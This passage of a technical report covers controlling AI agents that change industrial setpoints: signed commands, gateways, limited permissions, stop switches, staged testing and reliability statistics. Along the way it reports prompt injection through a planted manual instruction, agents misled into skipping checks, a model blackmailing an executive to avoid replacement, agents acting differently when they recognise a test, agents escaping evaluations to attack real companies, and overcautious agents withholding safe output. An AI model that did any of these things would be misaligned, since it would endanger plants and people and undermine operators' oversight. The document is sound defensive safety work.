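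Logs should record the AI under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If the agent used the operators' shared login, the batch record would list its setpoints under "operator", and an investigator could not tell its decisions from theirs.

The agencies also advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Where AI updates control logic, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when a person intervenes. At the reactor, the agent might choose setpoints between 62 and 68 °C on its own but have to wait for an operator after a foaming alarm. Because the operator is asked only occasionally, approval is less likely to become a routine click than if every setpoint needed it.

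Operators should also be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance how poor performance must be to trigger this. The agencies advise them to negotiate contracts that state which AI features a product contains and where the vendor hosts the models, and that let the operator switch those features off.

The agencies state that following the document is voluntary. Its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, including a system that warns of generator failures 30 days ahead, so a company connecting an agent that changes setpoints has to work out most of the details itself.

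Six of the same agencies published broader advice on AI agents in May 2026. Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability. On privilege, NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, notes that a single compromise can do more damage if the agent has too many privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends introducing agents step by step and limiting them to low-risk tasks. Controlling a reactor's temperature is hard to describe as low-risk unless other equipment limits what the agent can do.

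### Zero trust and security zones

CISA wrote its April 2026 guide with the FBI and the US departments of War, Energy and State. Under zero trust, a device or user doesn't gain access merely by being inside the network, and designers assume that an intruder may already be there. The agencies say office security measures shouldn't be applied wholesale to plants. For instance, a routine network scan can knock an old controller offline, and strict access rules could keep an operator from the controls in an emergency. The agencies treat emergency access as essential and suggest providing it through special accounts that expire quickly and leave a detailed record.

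For messages inside a plant, CISA and its partners usually consider signatures more important than encryption. A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, while encryption keeps the message secret. A setpoint of 68 °C has little need for secrecy, but changing it to 86 °C in transit could cause serious problems. Signing is also less likely than encryption to interrupt production, because equipment can still read an unencrypted message after the sender's certificate has expired.

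The guide also describes permissions for individual data points. If the reactor's PLC supports such rules, it could let the checker write only the temperature setpoint and read everything else. Plants already limit vendors' remote connections to agreed maintenance periods, which the guide calls just-in-time access. The guide has no section on AI agents, but an agent, like a vendor's technician, is an outsider that needs access to a few variables for a limited time.

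NSA published further zero trust advice in October 2026, mainly for defence networks. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* reports that NSA sees AI in OT as a source of new risks and attack surfaces. NSA's announcement set no deadline for adopting the advice, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*.

CISA aligned its April guide with IEC 62443, the main international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. A company using the series divides its plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and controls the paths between them, called conduits. At the reactor, the trip would be in one zone, the PLC and operator screens in a second, and the agent in a third. The checker would sit on the only conduit between the agent and the PLC. Nozomi Networks' *Zero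 Trust in OT* cites a 2024 paper from the International Society of Automation that shows how to meet zero trust objectives with the existing standards, so a plant that already follows them doesn't have to start again.

The company also sets a target security level for each zone, based on the attacker its defences should withstand:

| Security level | What the zone should withstand |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidental or casual misuse |
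| 2 | Deliberate attack with simple means and general skills |
| 3 | Deliberate attack with sophisticated means and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | The same, by an attacker with extensive resources and strong motivation |

Unlike safety integrity levels, security levels have no failure rates attached, because nobody can calculate how often a skilled attacker will succeed.

An agent complicates this scale because it can give an unskilled attacker the abilities of a skilled one. Someone with little skill and no knowledge of PLCs can plant an instruction in a supplier's manual, and the agent that reads it may be able to identify which setpoint to change. The company is safer if it treats the agent's zone as already compromised and builds its defences into the conduit.

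### One setpoint command, from signature to log

Sharif proposes a way to apply these ideas to single commands and sets out the steps in more detail than the government guides do. The proposal is an individual draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can post such a draft, and the IETF asks readers to cite drafts only as work in progress. The IETF has not adopted this one, which expires on 27 February 2027, so a company that followed it could not claim to comply with a standard.

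In his main example, an agent lowers a boiler's burner setpoint from 850 to 780 °C because the pressure is rising. Suppose the reactor's agent uses the same method to propose 68 °C.

The plant's certificate authority, a closely guarded computer that certifies other devices, issues the agent a passport. This is a signed file that names the agent, its owner and its site, lists what it may do and gives an expiry date. The passport also contains a public key, and the agent's software holds the matching private key. Only the private key can produce the agent's signature, but anyone with the public key can check it. The software should keep the private key away from the language model, which could repeat anything it has read.

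The software signs the 68 °C command together with a timestamp and a number that it never uses again. Without the timestamp and number, an intruder could record a valid command for 70 °C and replay it the next day, and its signature would still be valid.

The command then goes to a gateway between the agent and the PLC. The gateway checks the signatures on the passport and the command, and confirms that the plant has not withdrawn the passport. It also checks that the timestamp is less than 30 seconds old, that the number has not been used before, that the agent may write setpoints and that the value is within a safe range. Sharif puts the total delay at 1.87 milliseconds, which is negligible for a vessel that takes minutes to warm.

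If the command passes, the gateway translates it into plain Modbus, so the company doesn't have to modify an old PLC. Commands between the gateway and the PLC are therefore unsigned. Engineers have to set up the network so that only the gateway can connect to the PLC, or an intruder could bypass all the checks.

Together, these checks would still accept a command for 68 °C when 40% of the raw material is unreacted. A signature identifies the agent that sent the command, but an agent that has followed an attacker's planted instruction still produces a valid signature. The gateway therefore has to pass the command to the command checker before anything reaches the PLC.

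#### What the permission should contain

The passport in Sharif's example is too broad for the reactor. The middle column of the table shows illustrative limits that would suit the reactor better.

| Part of the permission | Reactor agent | Sharif's example passport |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Temperature setpoint of one reactor | Any setpoint in two zones of the site |
| Range | 60 to 70 °C | Not included; the gateway applies a range of its own |
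| Rate | 1 °C in 30 minutes | 10 write commands a minute |
| Duration | One 12-hour batch | Three months |
| Software | One approved model version, with its instructions and documents | The agent's name and type, without a version |

A limit of ten write commands a minute would allow 7,200 in one batch, but the agent needs only a few. Three months is also too long for the key to stay valid if someone steals it. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* cites research by the security company Elastic, which found that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Storing the key in a chip that never releases it would help more than an earlier expiry date, but the company should do both.

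The missing version matters because a retrained model could use the old passport and key, and the gateway would accept its commands as if they came from the model the company reviewed. If the model runs at the plant, engineers can calculate a fingerprint of its files and instructions and let the software sign commands only when the fingerprint matches the approved one. They can't do this for a model on a vendor's servers, so they have to rely on the contract.

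Other parts of Sharif's proposal also need work. It gives each agent a trust level from 0 to 4 and maps levels 1 to 4 to the security levels of IEC 62443. But those security levels describe how well a zone resists attack, and a well-protected key doesn't make the rest of the zone stronger. The proposal sets trust level 2 as the minimum for writing a single Modbus register, but its boiler example requires level 3 for the same operation. The boiler command is timestamped March 2024, two years before the date in its log entry, so a gateway applying the 30-second rule would have refused it. Passports can also carry clearance for commands to safety functions. A plant that keeps its trip separate should never grant that clearance to an agent.

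#### A record that shows tampering

The gateway logs each command with the agent's name, the old and new values, the signature and the result of the checks. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous entry, a short code calculated from that entry's contents. If someone later changed an entry from 70 to 68 °C to make a failed batch look normal, the entry's hash would no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

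A person who controlled the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the company needs a copy that this person can't change. CISA's April guide recommends pushing logs out of the OT network without giving the storage system any control over that network. In a November 2026 alert about attackers who use AI agents, CISA advised organisations to collect logs on a separate platform protected against tampering, MeriTalk reports.

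Sharif's log could show that the agent sent 68 °C, but not why the checker allowed it. For the reactor, each entry should also include the model version, the readings the checker used, any human approval and the temperature the vessel reached. The log should keep refused proposals as well. If an agent proposes 78 °C twenty times in a night and is refused each time, it has done no damage, but staff need to find out why it kept proposing it.

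#### Withdrawing the permission

If staff suspect that someone has taken over the agent, the certificate authority sends every gateway a signed notice withdrawing the agent's passport. Sharif requires the notice to reach all gateways within one second, after which they refuse the agent's commands. The withdrawal is permanent, so the agent needs a new passport before it can return.

Withdrawing a passport works only if the gateways receive the notice. When part of a power grid becomes isolated, Sharif has the gateways there keep using the last list they received, so they would accept an agent whose passport the plant had since withdrawn. A permission that expires after ten minutes unless the plant renews it would end even if every link failed. A fault in the renewal service would disconnect a healthy agent, but at the reactor this would do little harm because the fallback controller takes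 over. The company can use short permissions and withdrawal notices together.

The draft's emergency override is harder to justify. If the plant has withdrawn a passport by mistake or let it expire, a person at the gateway can create a temporary one that lasts up to an hour. The temporary passport has the highest trust level, which the boiler agent didn't have before the emergency. In a reactor emergency, staff should run the plant without the agent and investigate the passport afterwards.

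### Permissions that run out or apply only once

A passport like Sharif's lists what an agent may do in general. Researchers have also studied narrower permissions, including ones that an agent uses up. *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for writing such permissions and software that enforces them. Its examples involve files and email, but the main difficulty it describes would also arise in a plant.

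Widening an agent's permission can block legitimate work as well as allow a forbidden action. Suppose an agent may change the setpoint of reactor A once and of reactor B once. The software searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The list contains "one change to B", then "one change to A", so the agent can change A and then B. An engineer then widens the first permission to "one change to A or B". Now changing A uses up the widened permission, and the change to B fails because only "one change to A" remains. The agent could also change A twice, which nobody intended.

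The researchers tested their checks on 51 revisions they had written. The checks certified all 21 that preserved every legitimate sequence and none of the 30 that broke one. Passing these checks doesn't make a revision safe. If the company raised the agent's limit from four setpoint changes per batch to six, every old sequence would still work, but a safety reviewer would have to consider the two extra changes. The software counts failed attempts against the limit, which suits a plant because a PLC that doesn't reply may still have carried out the command.

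*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) ties each permission to one exact movement of a simulated 30-tonne excavator. The excavator needs a single-use "lease" that is valid only for that movement and only from close to the approved starting position. Immediately before the movement starts, a gateway rechecks the lease and the operator's current instructions, because the operator may have changed them since approving the movement, for example by closing the site where the bucket was to be emptied.

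In a test with 552 attack cases and 120 legitimate requests, this method allowed no unauthorised movement and accepted every legitimate request. A simpler gateway, which made the full checks at approval but afterwards checked only that the permission was genuine, unexpired and unused, allowed 120 unauthorised movements. A third version required exactly the same position as at approval and rejected 24 legitimate requests because the machine had drifted by 4 millimetres. The reactor would also need some tolerance for small changes, since its temperature will rarely be identical at approval and at execution.

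The researchers also closed the site while the excavator was moving with a full bucket. With no checks after the start, the excavator dropped up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil on the closed site. With a check every 10 milliseconds and a planned stop, no soil fell there if the site closed before dumping began, and at most 0.33 cubic metres fell if it closed later. Freezing the target position instead reduced the maximum to 0.24 cubic metres, but when the machine froze during a swing, its motor reached its limit and the arm swung back by up to 25 degrees. The simulation paused the excavator while the software calculated each planned stop, typically for 0.14 seconds, so the results don't show what a moving one would do in that time.

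A setpoint also stays in effect after the agent sends it. If the agent sets a vessel to 70 °C and staff withdraw the agent's permission a minute later, the PLC will still heat the vessel to 70 °C.

### The stop switch

Withdrawing the agent's permission is therefore only part of stopping it. The stop switch also has to replace the agent's last setpoint and put the fallback controller in charge. At the reactor, an operator could press a button wired to the PLC. The PLC would then ignore all further commands from the checker, return to its own setpoint of 65 °C and, if too much raw material remained unreacted, close the feed. The trip would keep working throughout.

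The shutdown switch must work without the agent's cooperation. Sharif requires agents to cease all operations when they lose their passports. That is a reasonable rule for well-behaved software, but the operator can't depend on an agent following it. A button on the vendor's website is also unreliable because it needs the internet connection and the vendor's servers. The switch should act on equipment that the plant controls and still work if the network fails or the agent is sending a thousand proposals a second.

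It also has to close every route the agent could use. An agent with access to the reactor's setpoint may also have a login for engineering software, where it could edit the control program. Engineers need a complete list of the agent's connections to find these routes. CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of AI components and the equipment that relies on them.

On a grid, an abrupt stop could cause the disturbance the operator wants to prevent. Shutting down dozens of battery sites at once could remove as much power as the failure of a large power plant. The shutdown switch should instead block new commands, briefly hold each battery at its present output and transfer the sites to conventional software one at a time.

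Staff have to test the switch regularly because, like the reactor's trip, it can fail without anyone noticing. For example, if a hidden fault disabled it once in 20 years, it would be out of action 2.5% of the time with yearly tests and about 0.2% with monthly ones. Operators at the reactor could test it at the end of a batch, when a mistake would do little harm, but they should occasionally press the button while the agent is working and with its network link cut.

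Shutdown rehearsals should test the staff as well as the stop button. CISA's April guide recommends reviewing incident plans at least every quarter and testing them at least once a year. The plans should name the people authorised to disconnect systems and specify when they should do so. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reports that, after several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents exceeded their authorised scope, US agencies listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for such incidents and recovering from them. At the reactor, the night operator should be able to stop the agent without calling a manager.

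If a plant would fall back on manual control, its managers also need to know how long staff could sustain it. *New report urges stronger OT security* (The IT Nerd, 2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours. The reactor's fallback is automatic, so it could run for weeks while engineers examined the log. The agent should stay disconnected until they have found the cause, and reconnecting it should require a new permission from someone other than the person who wants the batch finished.

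## Testing an agent before it touches the plant

Before a company gives an agent permission to act, it needs evidence of how the agent behaves. Engineers can gather this evidence in four stages, each closer to the real plant than the last.

| Stage | Where the agent's readings come from | What happens to its commands |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Records of past batches | Nothing; staff compare them with what the operators did |
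| Simulation | A computer model of the reactor | The model responds to them |
| Hardware in the loop | The same model, wired to a real PLC and command checker | Real equipment processes them and the model responds |
| Shadow mode | The live reactor | Software records them and does not carry them out |

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of AI agents that run computer networks, arranges tests in a similar ladder, from fixed prompts to a live testbed. A high score on fixed prompts is evidence only that the model can write plausible operational text.

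### Replaying past batches

In a replay, software gives the agent old plant records in order and hides everything that came later. The test is cheap and harmless, and it shows whether the agent interprets the plant's data correctly. Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, built nine such tasks from the records of a real plant that produces very dry air. In five, the agent had to interpret readings, and in four it had to diagnose a past incident. Each task contained traps, where the data suggested a plausible but wrong conclusion.

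Four open-weight models avoided the main trap in 60.5% of trials when they had only the names and units of the measurements, and in 80.2% when the prompt included a written description of the plant. They made much less use of information they had to look up. When the lessons of past incidents were in a searchable journal, the models called the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. A company therefore has to replay its records with the same documents and tools the agent will have in operation.

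Replay can't show how well an agent controls a plant, because the records contain only the results of what operators did. The medicine reactor has almost always run at 65 °C. If the agent proposes 68 °C for a batch from last March, the records don't show how the batch would have turned out at that temperature. Scoring the agent by how often it agrees with the operators wouldn't solve this, because an agent that always chose 65 °C would get a nearly perfect score.

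A few recorded batches at other temperatures may not show how temperature affects yield. Suppose operators lowered the setpoint to 62 °C only when a batch was already foaming, and those batches yielded less. The records would make 62 °C look like a bad choice even if the foam caused the whole loss.

The replay also becomes less realistic as it goes on. After the agent first requests 68 °C, the next recorded reading still comes from a vessel held at 65 °C. The reactor appears not to respond, so the agent may ask for more heat. Its later commands are then poor evidence of what it would do in a vessel that responded.

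### Where simulators mislead

A simulator responds to the agent's actions, so engineers can use it to test temperatures the plant has never run at and faults nobody would deliberately cause in a real plant. At 1,000 times real speed, it can also run a 12-hour batch in 43 seconds.

Engineers usually fit the simulator to plant data, which cover only the conditions in which the plant has run. Suppose they measured the reactor's heat release between 60 and 70 °C, where it rises from 35 to 71 kW. A straight line through those two points stays within about 3 kW of the true curve over that range, a gap that ordinary measurement scatter could hide. At 85 °C, however, the line gives 124 kW, while the real reaction releases 200 kW. The line also stays below the jacket's cooling capacity at every temperature, so a simulator built on it could not produce a runaway, although the real reactor runs away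 above 93 °C.

Reinforcement learning makes simulator errors more dangerous because the algorithm searches for whatever earns the most reward in the simulator. If the simulator understates the heat at 80 °C and higher temperatures speed up the batch, the trained controller will tend to move towards that temperature.

In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) measured how much a mismatch between test and use can matter. They used reinforcement learning to train controllers for a simulated paper machine and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Their screening method approves a controller, rejects it, or abstains and leaves a conventional controller in charge. A controller failed if its score for broken limits, worst cases and recovery time was too low in more than 5% of test conditions.

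Of the controllers the method approved, 4.4% failed. The share rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed by 10% from those in the specification, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Recalibrating the method as conditions changed reduced the failure rate in the 30% case to 9.2%. A failure here does not mean a plant accident, since conventional PID control failed 22.3% of the time on the same measure. Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees hold only relative to the simulator, and they recommend testing in shadow mode as a further step.

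Checks on the paper machine's simulator compared it with production records on the spread of the readings, their pattern over time and the response to sudden changes. Such checks are worth doing, but a well-run plant's records contain few examples of the conditions in which a mistake would be dangerous.

### Results on simulated plants and grids

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) compares two ways of using reinforcement learning on a simulated chemical batch process. An agent that controlled the process directly broke the limits in 1.54% of all states. Agents that could only adjust the settings of a written recipe stayed within the limits in the batches examined. If the states were evenly spaced, 1.54% of a 12-hour batch would be about 11 minutes.

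This can happen even when training goes well, because standard reinforcement learning doesn't enforce limits. According to *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), methods that do handle limits mostly enforce them on average, while process plants typically need them to hold at every moment.

Short test runs can also miss problems that develop slowly. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026), each run on a simulated grid of 59 lines lasts at most 200 time steps. At the simulator's usual five minutes per step, a run covers less than 17 hours, so a weakness that built up over a week would not appear.

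Early tests of language-model agents showed that they could find a good action, while newer tests count the bad ones. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested whether small OpenAI models could plan recoveries from faults in a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor. Conventional software checked each plan against interlocks and operating limits, and a fallback took over if no acceptable plan appeared in time. The agents found valid plans quickly enough for both processes. However, the framework checks plans in a simulation and the evaluation was also simulated, so the evaluation could miss an error common to both simulations.

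*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) reports how often an agent based on Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model, attempted unsafe actions under two configurations of checks. Each configuration was tested in 24 normal episodes, 24 with ambiguous information and 24 with drifting conditions.

| Configuration | Unsafe attempts, normal episodes | Unsafe attempts, other episodes | Blocked | Carried out | Episodes completed |
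|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 54 of 72 |
| Second | 0 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 52 of 72 |

A test limited to normal episodes would have shown a perfect completion rate, with 48 tasks completed out of 48. The 64 blocked attempts are weak evidence because, as in Rafy's grid test, the same rules defined the unsafe attempts and blocked them. In the first configuration, all 18 unfinished episodes reached the six-turn limit and passed to a person, and the test did not cover what that person did next.

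#### Claude agents on a simulated grid

*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested agents on a simulated distribution grid with 26 solar installations whose output the operator had restricted. An agent received a request to lift part of the restriction and had to approve, reduce, reject or escalate it. A request was unsafe if it would push the voltage more than 5% above its nominal value. The agent saw only the operator's data, which could be wrong, while a hidden evaluator scored its decisions using the true state of the grid.

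Xia ran three Claude models in November 2026 without any outside check on their decisions. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in excessive voltage.

| Who decided | Falsified readings | Falsified readings and a note that no check was needed | Wrong wiring records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script that trusted its data | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
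| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |

The models did better than Xia expected because they usually compared the operator's data with independent customer meters without being told to. But a single sentence in a note made two of them skip or misdirect the check. Adding checking rules to the prompt did not clearly help. With wrong wiring records, the failures changed from 4, 1 and 0 to 1, 4 and 2, a difference that chance could explain. A check outside the agent, applied to the same decisions, removed seven of the eight failures in the table's Claude rows.

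The outside check worked because it used the independent meters. In a separate test with falsified readings, a check that relied on the operator's own data approved 95% of unsafe requests, while Xia's version approved 3.1%. Xia's version also refused 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit. Staff at the reactor should therefore test the command checker with a faulty main probe as well as a faulty agent.

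Agents can also be too cautious. When the data were correct, the agents released only 68 to 76% of the solar power that was safe to release. An agent that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test that counted only accidents, so a test has to report both accidents and how much safe power the agent released. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) also uses a hidden evaluator to recompute the physics of grid studies. It penalises reports that wrongly call a grid safe, and separately measures how many real problems the agent found.

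### Judging the proposed action

An agent can diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend the wrong action. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a language model's industrial advice is admissible, meaning that the evidence supports it, the agent has authority to give it and its predicted consequences are acceptable. The team is from the AI company Refiant and Imperial College London.

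The evaluation turns each answer into a structured record of the proposed action, the diagnosis, the evidence, the checks made and the fallback. Conventional software, not a language model, then tests the record against a profile of the plant at five gates.

Suppose the flow of cooling water to the medicine reactor drops. The agent correctly identifies a partly blocked filter and recommends lowering the setpoint to 60 °C while the feed continues.

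| Gate | Question | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Is the record complete, and does it match the plant's description? | Passes |
| Evidence | Are the readings valid and current? | Passes; two flow meters agree |
| Hazard | Does the record address the hazard that matters? | Passes; it names the loss of cooling |
| Admissibility | May this agent take this action in this state? | Passes; 60 °C is within the approved range |
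| Consequences | Does the predicted outcome stay within limits? | Fails; after three hours, more than a third of the raw material is unreacted |

A record that fails any gate gets no score, so a fluent explanation can't make up for a dangerous action. Records that pass every gate get a weighted score that also counts how useful the action is. The plant profile sets how far ahead the simulation must run. The system under test must not be able to choose this period, because the 60 °C advice would have passed a one-hour simulation.

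Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority: advice only, bounded actions that a person approves, and autonomous actions within set limits. The same recommendation can pass at one level and fail at another. The evaluation also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as proper actions when the evidence is poor or the agent lacks authority. In one case, involving a distillation column, the agent must escalate.

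The August 2026 release of ADMITBench contains no model scores and covers only two plants, a cooled reactor and a distillation column, with profiles by the same team. It has no hidden cases, so developers could tune a model to the published ones. Misra and colleagues state that a pass is not permission to deploy. For the medicine company, the gates are more useful than the published cases. Its engineers could build a profile for their own reactor, largely from the hazard study and operating procedures they already have.

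### Real controllers and a simulated process

In the third stage, engineers wire the real PLC and command checker to a computer that simulates the vessel. The computer produces the signal the temperature probe would send, reads the valve position the PLC outputs and calculates the next temperature.

This stage finds errors that a pure simulation leaves out. The PLC may store temperatures in tenths of a degree, so 68 °C has to arrive as 680. Two devices may use different registers for the setpoint, or a message may take four seconds when the design assumed one. Staff can also test faults that would be reckless to cause on a live reactor. They can freeze the probe signal at 64 °C, unplug the agent in the middle of a command, stop the checker, or press the stop switch while the agent is sending proposals.

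The real PLC runs at normal speed, so a full batch on the rig takes 12 hours. Engineers use the rig to test faults and timing, and run the many routine batches on the faster simulator. The rig still calculates the chemistry, so it has the same errors as the simulator near the limits.

In July 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory announced a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other OT. The department's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods that would also suit the reactor. In one, testers change a single component, such as the instructions or a tool, and measure the effect. In the other, they make a scenario harder until the model fails. For the reactor, staff could block 10% of the cooling flow, then 20%, and so on until the agent sent a dangerous proposal. If that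 happened at 40%, they would know to disconnect the agent before the blockage reached that level, which they could not learn from repeated tests at 10%.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the agent receives the live reactor's readings and proposes setpoints as if it were in control. The command checker tests each proposal, and software logs the proposal, the result of the check and what the operators did. Engineers should leave out the connection that would carry commands to the PLC, because a setting that only disables it can be configured incorrectly.

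Live data contain noise, missing readings and odd batches that a simulator's designers didn't think of. Shadow mode shows how often the agent stops responding, how often the checker would have refused it, and whether its proposals make sense when a new supplier's raw material behaves differently. Operators shouldn't see the proposals during the test, because some would follow them and the agent would then be influencing the plant.

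Shadow mode shares replay's main weakness, because the reactor never carries out the agent's proposals. If the agent proposes 68 °C and staff keep 65 °C, nobody learns what 68 °C would have done. Engineers can estimate the result by starting a simulation from the live state, but its accuracy depends on the simulator. Asking the agent for one setpoint at the start of each batch, as in the four-week trial described earlier, avoids misleading it with a vessel that doesn't respond to its proposals.

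### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the agent runs in shadow mode for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a dangerous proposal. Its true error rate is probably not zero, because an agent with a low rate could also pass. If errors occur at random at a constant rate r, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

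e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = 2.996 ÷ n, or about 3 ÷ n

After 840 hours without a dangerous proposal, the company can be 95% confident that the agent makes no more than 3 ÷ 840, or about 0.0036, dangerous proposals an hour. A rate of about one every 12 days is far too high for a safety claim. SIL 1, the lowest safety grade, allows at most 0.00001 failures an hour. Showing that the agent meets this limit with the same confidence would take 300,000 hours without a dangerous proposal.

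| Highest error rate to rule out | Error-free running needed |
|---|---|
| Once in 12 days | 35 days |
| Once a year | 3 years |
| Once in 10 years | 30 years |
| 0.00001 an hour (SIL 1 ceiling) | 34 years |
| 0.000001 an hour (SIL 2 ceiling) | 342 years |

A single error during the test raises the test time needed for SIL 1 from 34 to 54 years, because the bound on the error rate becomes about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of test hours. Replacing the model restarts the count. If the company installed a new version every quarter, no version would run for more than about 2,190 hours, and the lowest possible bound on the error rate would be about one error a month.

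#### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the system does not change, that test conditions match later use and that the tests are independent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues more generally that test methods depend on assumptions that agentic systems weaken by design.

It is easy to overestimate how many independent tests a trial contains. With falsified readings and no misleading note, Xia's three models caused no failures in 174 unsafe requests, and Xia gives a 95% upper bound of 2.1%. The simple formula gives 1.7%, while Xia's figure matches a two-sided interval, which uses 3.7 ÷ n. But the 174 requests came from only 29 situations, each given to all three models in two versions. If the models tend to fail or succeed together in a given situation, the evidence is closer to 29 tests, and the simple formula's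 bound rises to about 10%.

A simulator running at 1,000 times real speed covers 300,000 hours in under two weeks. A failure-free run would support the SIL 1 figure for the simulated reactor, but to claim that figure for the real one, the company would also have to show that the simulator is accurate in rare and dangerous conditions, where data is scarcest.

#### Reducing the burden

The most effective remedy is to claim a lower reliability for the agent. In the earlier calculation, a command checker built to the safety standard kept the reactor close to its risk target even if the agent made ten dangerous proposals a year. To support the claim that the agent will make no more than ten a year, the company needs about 110 days (0.3 years) of error-free shadow running.

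Staging dangerous situations also saves time. Suppose cooling fails once in ten years, and the company wants the agent to make such a failure worse no more than once in 100 years. As with the nuclear plant's feedwater agent, waiting for evidence would take 300 years. On the test rig, staff could stage 30 different cooling failures. If the agent handled them all, its error rate in such failures would be below about 10%, so it would make a real one worse less than about once in 100 years. This estimate doesn't hold if cooling fails more often than the company assumed, or if the staged failures are easier than real ones.

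Jang and colleagues also found that the choice of test conditions affects how many simulation runs are needed. Their method concentrated on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, especially those likely to occur in use. It needed about 152 runs per controller, compared with 280 and 320 for two other screening methods. Roughly halving the number of runs is useful, but it makes little difference to a requirement of 34 years.

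### Isolating the test site

A test site needs its own protection because an agent can act outside the test. In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on a July incident in which its agents left a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Those agents had hacking tools and tasks, which a setpoint agent wouldn't have, but the incidents show that staff can't assume a system is harmless just because they are running a test.

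At the reactor, the most likely problem is that a command meant for the simulated vessel reaches the real one. This could happen if someone connects the test rig's network to the plant's, because engineers often build the rig by copying the live plant's configuration, including its network addresses and passwords. An old PLC would obey the command. The rig should therefore have its own network, addresses and keys, with no route to the plant. Staff can bring in recorded data on storage media they have checked or through a one-way link.

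The rig should have no general internet access. If the agent uses a vendor's online model, engineers can allow a connection to that service only. The agent must not be able to read the answers or the scoring program. Joo and Kim used AI models to score their trials and had to replace one model after finding that it had seen their notes.

### Agents that recognise a test

Some language models behave differently when they conclude they are being tested. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 acted as an email agent that learned it would be replaced and could blackmail the executive responsible. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being evaluated. The gap is large, but it does not prove that the belief caused the difference, because the runs may have differed in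 other ways.

Volkswagen programmed the conventional controllers in its diesel engines to detect an official emissions test and reduce pollution only while it lasted. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions from cars on the road. A learned agent might also behave differently during a test, even if nobody intended it.

*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control a simulated robot, uses a classifier to label whether the model's output or visible reasoning in each run shows awareness of an evaluation. The classifier can't detect awareness that a model doesn't express, so a label of no awareness is weak evidence that the model was unaware. The benchmark also counts a hazardous action when the model first declined and then gave way under pressure.

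An agent could recognise the reactor's simulator from noise-free readings, batch names such as "TEST-04" or a cooling failure every afternoon. Engineers can add recorded noise, use ordinary names and mix faults with many uneventful batches. Shadow mode is harder to recognise because the data are real, although an agent that remembers its proposals may notice that the setpoint never follows them.

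Staff can then compare the agent's behaviour in simulation and in shadow mode. If the checker refuses 1 proposal in 1,000 in simulation but 1 in 50 in shadow mode under similar conditions, the company should stop relying on the simulation results, whether the simulator is poor or the agent recognised that it was in a simulation.

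## Live trials and the decision to authorise

Shadow mode ends when someone lets the agent's proposals affect the plant. Google, the Japanese chemical company JSR and the Saudi oil company Aramco have each taken that step with a learned controller. These are the best available precedents for the reactor, but the companies and their suppliers wrote the published accounts.

### Learned controllers already in use

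In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for data centre cooling equipment. Managers decided whether to follow the recommendations, and MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports cooling energy savings of around 40%. But *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. Google therefore let the AI control the cooling equipment directly.

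Every five minutes, the AI reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and discards any action it has low confidence in. It checks the rest against limits the operators wrote, and the data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions again. Operators can switch off AI control at any time, and the system then changes smoothly to conventional rules. This is close to the design with a command checker and a fallback controller.

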